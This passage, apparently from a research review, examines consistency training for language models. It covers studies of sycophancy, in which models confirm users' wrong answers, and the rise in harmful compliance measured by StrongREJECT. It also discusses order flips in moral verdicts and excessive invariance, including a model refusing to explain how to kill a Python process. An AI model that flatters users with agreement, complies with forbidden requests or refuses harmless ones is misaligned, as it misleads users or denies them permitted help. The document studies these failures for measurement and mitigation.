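One reply is that developers should train only on good answers to the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues did this by keeping only the requests that the model refused in plain form. Africa and Mani similarly explain why their results differ from earlier ones. The earlier studies used ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, whereas Africa and Mani's models had already learned to agree with users.

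That explanation makes sense for copying clean answers in general, but it doesn't easily fit the paper's BCT and ACT experiments. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the model's answer to it could be wrong but not sycophantic in the usual sense. Damage to the model's arithmetic seems at least as likely to have caused the increase.

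The paper doesn't test a filter that keeps only correct answers. In the closest experiment, a separate reward model, trained on preferences between answers, picked the best of several candidates. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the reward model always picks an answer, even when every candidate agrees with the user's mistake, while a filter would discard that prompt. For these problems, a short program could calculate the right answer and check each candidate against it.

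Filtering would probably prevent the worst cases of entrenchment, in which the model learns to repeat a known error. But it wouldn't correct the errors it removes from the training set, and it can't guarantee good behaviour on other prompts. Africa and Mani used the StrongREJECT test to measure compliance with forbidden requests, which the training did not target. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. In the main text they treat this as an increase in harmful compliance, although in one passage of the appendix they treat higher scores as safer. Their advice to repeat safety tests after consistency training therefore applies even to a developer with a good filter.

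The danger may also be smaller in practice than the artificial models suggest. The sycophantic ones learned from about 20 examples, repeated ten times or more, and then confirmed 78% of wrong answers, whereas untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided 86% of wrong suggestions in Irpan and colleagues' test. Models as sycophantic as the artificial ones are the most likely to reproduce the habit in their own training data. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiments with the five self-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the version without prior chat training and fell by 0.2 points in the version with it. Even so, a milder fault could survive in the same way on questions where a model usually gets the clean prompt wrong, as in the example of the ten quarrels.

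### Steadier about order but not about people

A model can also become more consistent in one respect but not in another. For instance, using BCT to train a model to resist suggested answers did not make its answers to ordinary paraphrases more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a similar gap in moral verdicts.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, on 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. They used a logic solver to check that the facts of each dilemma allowed a character to fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, writing eight arguments at a time. It then judged its own arguments by comparing every pair in both orders, which took 56 comparisons. Reinforcement learning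 made the model more likely to write the kinds of argument that won.

Training therefore rewarded the quality of an argument. If the judge changed its preference when the two arguments swapped places, the pair counted as a tie, but the model got no reward for giving the same verdict when a dilemma's options swapped places. The table shows the results on three outside tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
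|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Verdict changes with the order of options, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Sides with the narrator in both tellings of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing, scored by the tested model | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing, scored by a larger model | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Chooses the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

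The third row also measures consistency. Each advice post has a second version told from the other side, and if a model supports the narrator in both, its two verdicts contradict each other. Training halved the effect of the order of options but left this contradiction almost as common as before. Framing acceptance, which means answering within the user's assumptions instead of questioning them, rose according to both scorers. They give very different rates for it, so the size of the increase means little.

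The trained model wrote "must" and "should" far more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". Hedged advice fell from 25.5% of replies to 6.2%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one quickly, and that the user's own premises are the easiest to use. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test whether the two changes develop together during training.

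Training made the model's verdicts more consistent, but not its preferences between arguments. When the model compared pairs of arguments written by people, the share of its preferences that changed with the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. On the pairs where it was consistent both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings stayed at about 82%.

Order flips were also easy to reduce without training. Four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to discourage flips, lowered them to 2.1%. Four chosen to discourage sycophancy reduced siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. Even four random examples lowered order flips to 4.3%, though siding with both narrators rose to 48.8%. A low rate of order flips is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoned about the dilemma.

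The experiment didn't test consistency training, since nobody trained the model to give both narrators the same verdict. It shows that stability under reordering doesn't transfer to a change of narrator, but leaves open whether direct training would help. The ambiguous scenarios have no agreed answer, so fewer flips there couldn't have made the model more accurate. The drop on fables is small, though its 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points makes it unlikely that the choice of fables alone explains it. A fable test with one approved moral per story measures interpretation more than judgement of harm. The study covers one small model, with one training run per configuration. Two variants of the training produced the same overall pattern and somewhat more sycophancy.

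### Ignoring a fact that matters

Training a model to ignore many small changes can teach it to ignore important ones, a fault known as excessive invariance. A model has this fault if it refuses to explain both how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines this question for image classifiers. Developers commonly train these to keep the same label when an image's pixels change by no more than a fixed amount. This assumes that such a small change never alters the correct label, but the researchers could turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

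They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every input, all inputs with the same right label are closer than any input with a different one. Suppose the distance isn't aligned for some input x, and let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Some other input with the same label as x must then lie further away than ε*. The developer has two choices:

- If ε is at most ε*, the training doesn't cover that more distant input, and the model may wrongly change its verdict.
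- If ε is greater than ε*, the training covers the nearest input with a different label, and the model wrongly keeps its verdict.

The questions about getting into a flat have this structure. A rule to ignore all one-word changes would apply to the burglary question but not to the harmless paraphrase.

A perfectly aligned measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. With such a measure, anyone could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. The proof means that training for invariance within a fixed distance can't guarantee that a model avoids both errors, although a perfect classifier would make neither.

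Their experiments show that a formal guarantee can be misleading. One digit classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any pixel changes within a set limit. The researchers made changes within that limit and asked people to label the results. When the researchers altered the images by hand, people saw a different digit from the original in 88% of cases, and the model's label matched theirs in only 12%. With automatic changes, people saw a different digit in 37% of cases, and the model's label matched theirs in 60%. A model that never changed its answer would match people's labels about as often.

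Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in text. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models much smaller than today's chatbots, on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, or replaced one word with its opposite, which usually should. The table gives the results for BERT, with the error rates measured on examples chosen to make the model fail.

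| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Wrongly changed its answer after synonyms | Wrongly kept its answer after an opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training on synonyms | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonyms throughout training | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

Training on random synonyms made the model's verdicts the most stable, but it also made the model miss more real changes in meaning. RoBERTa showed the same pattern more strongly, and its rate of missed changes rose from 56% to 67%. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The milder adversarial method made the verdict less likely to change with the wording, without causing more missed changes. This suggests that the trade-off appears mainly when training pushes hard for stability.

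The balanced method trains on both kinds of change. The version in the table adds this penalty to the usual loss:

α × d(original, synonym version) + β × max(0, m − d(original, opposite version))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, α and β are weights, and m is the minimum distance that texts with different meanings should keep. The penalty pulls paraphrases together and pushes texts with different meanings apart. With m = 1, a version with the opposite meaning adds 0.7β to the penalty at distance 0.3 and nothing at distance 1. Compared with training on random synonyms, training with this penalty reduced the share of meaning changes the model missed by more than two fifths, but synonyms fooled the model more often.

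The measurements are imperfect because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the right answer. The test also used the same kind of replacement as the balanced training, so it doesn't show that the model would notice other relevant changes. Still, the result supports adding counterfactual pairs to any training for invariance. López-Ávila and colleagues' political pairs had a similar effect on refusals in a chatbot. Without such pairs, consistency training can make models less responsive to relevant changes, as Gupta and colleagues found when models stopped following correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

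### A test set that separates the failures

A test needs at least four versions of each quarrel to detect all three failures in moral verdicts. Suppose a man misses his sister's wedding to go fishing, and readers agree that he did nothing wrong because she had told him not to come. The test would include this original, a copy with the answer options reversed, and a copy told by the sister, which should all get the same verdict. It would also include a copy that should get a different verdict because he had promised to attend and she was counting on him.

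The table applies such a test to four invented models. Readers blame the narrator in half of the originals and the other person in the rest. The relevant change always reverses the right verdict. A flip means the model blames a different person.

| Model | Flips when options reverse | Flips when the narrator changes | Right on originals | Right after the relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
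| Has settled on wrong verdicts in 30% of quarrels | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Always sides with the narrator | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges originals well but ignores the changed fact | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All four models score perfectly on the order of options, and only the last column separates the first model from all three others. A single score could count a quarrel as passed only if the model gets every version right. The separate columns are still worth reporting, because the developer can use them to see which kind of training to change.

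Half of the relevant changes in the test should shift blame towards the narrator and half away from him, so that a general tendency to blame or excuse doesn't help. Relevant changes should sometimes be shorter than irrelevant ones, or a model could pass by responding to the amount of new text. The test should also include kinds of rewording that the training left out, and repeated runs of the unchanged prompt to measure noise.

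The test should also include quarrels that divide readers, since models flip most on those, but they should count only towards consistency. For the accuracy columns, people have to judge both the original and the version with the changed fact. The number of quarrels needed depends on how small a loss of accuracy the developer wants to detect. Suppose training lowers accuracy by three points, about the drop on the fables, and changes whether the model is right in 10% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the developer needs about 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03², or 870, quarrels. With five readers for each of the two versions, that comes to 8,700 human judgements.
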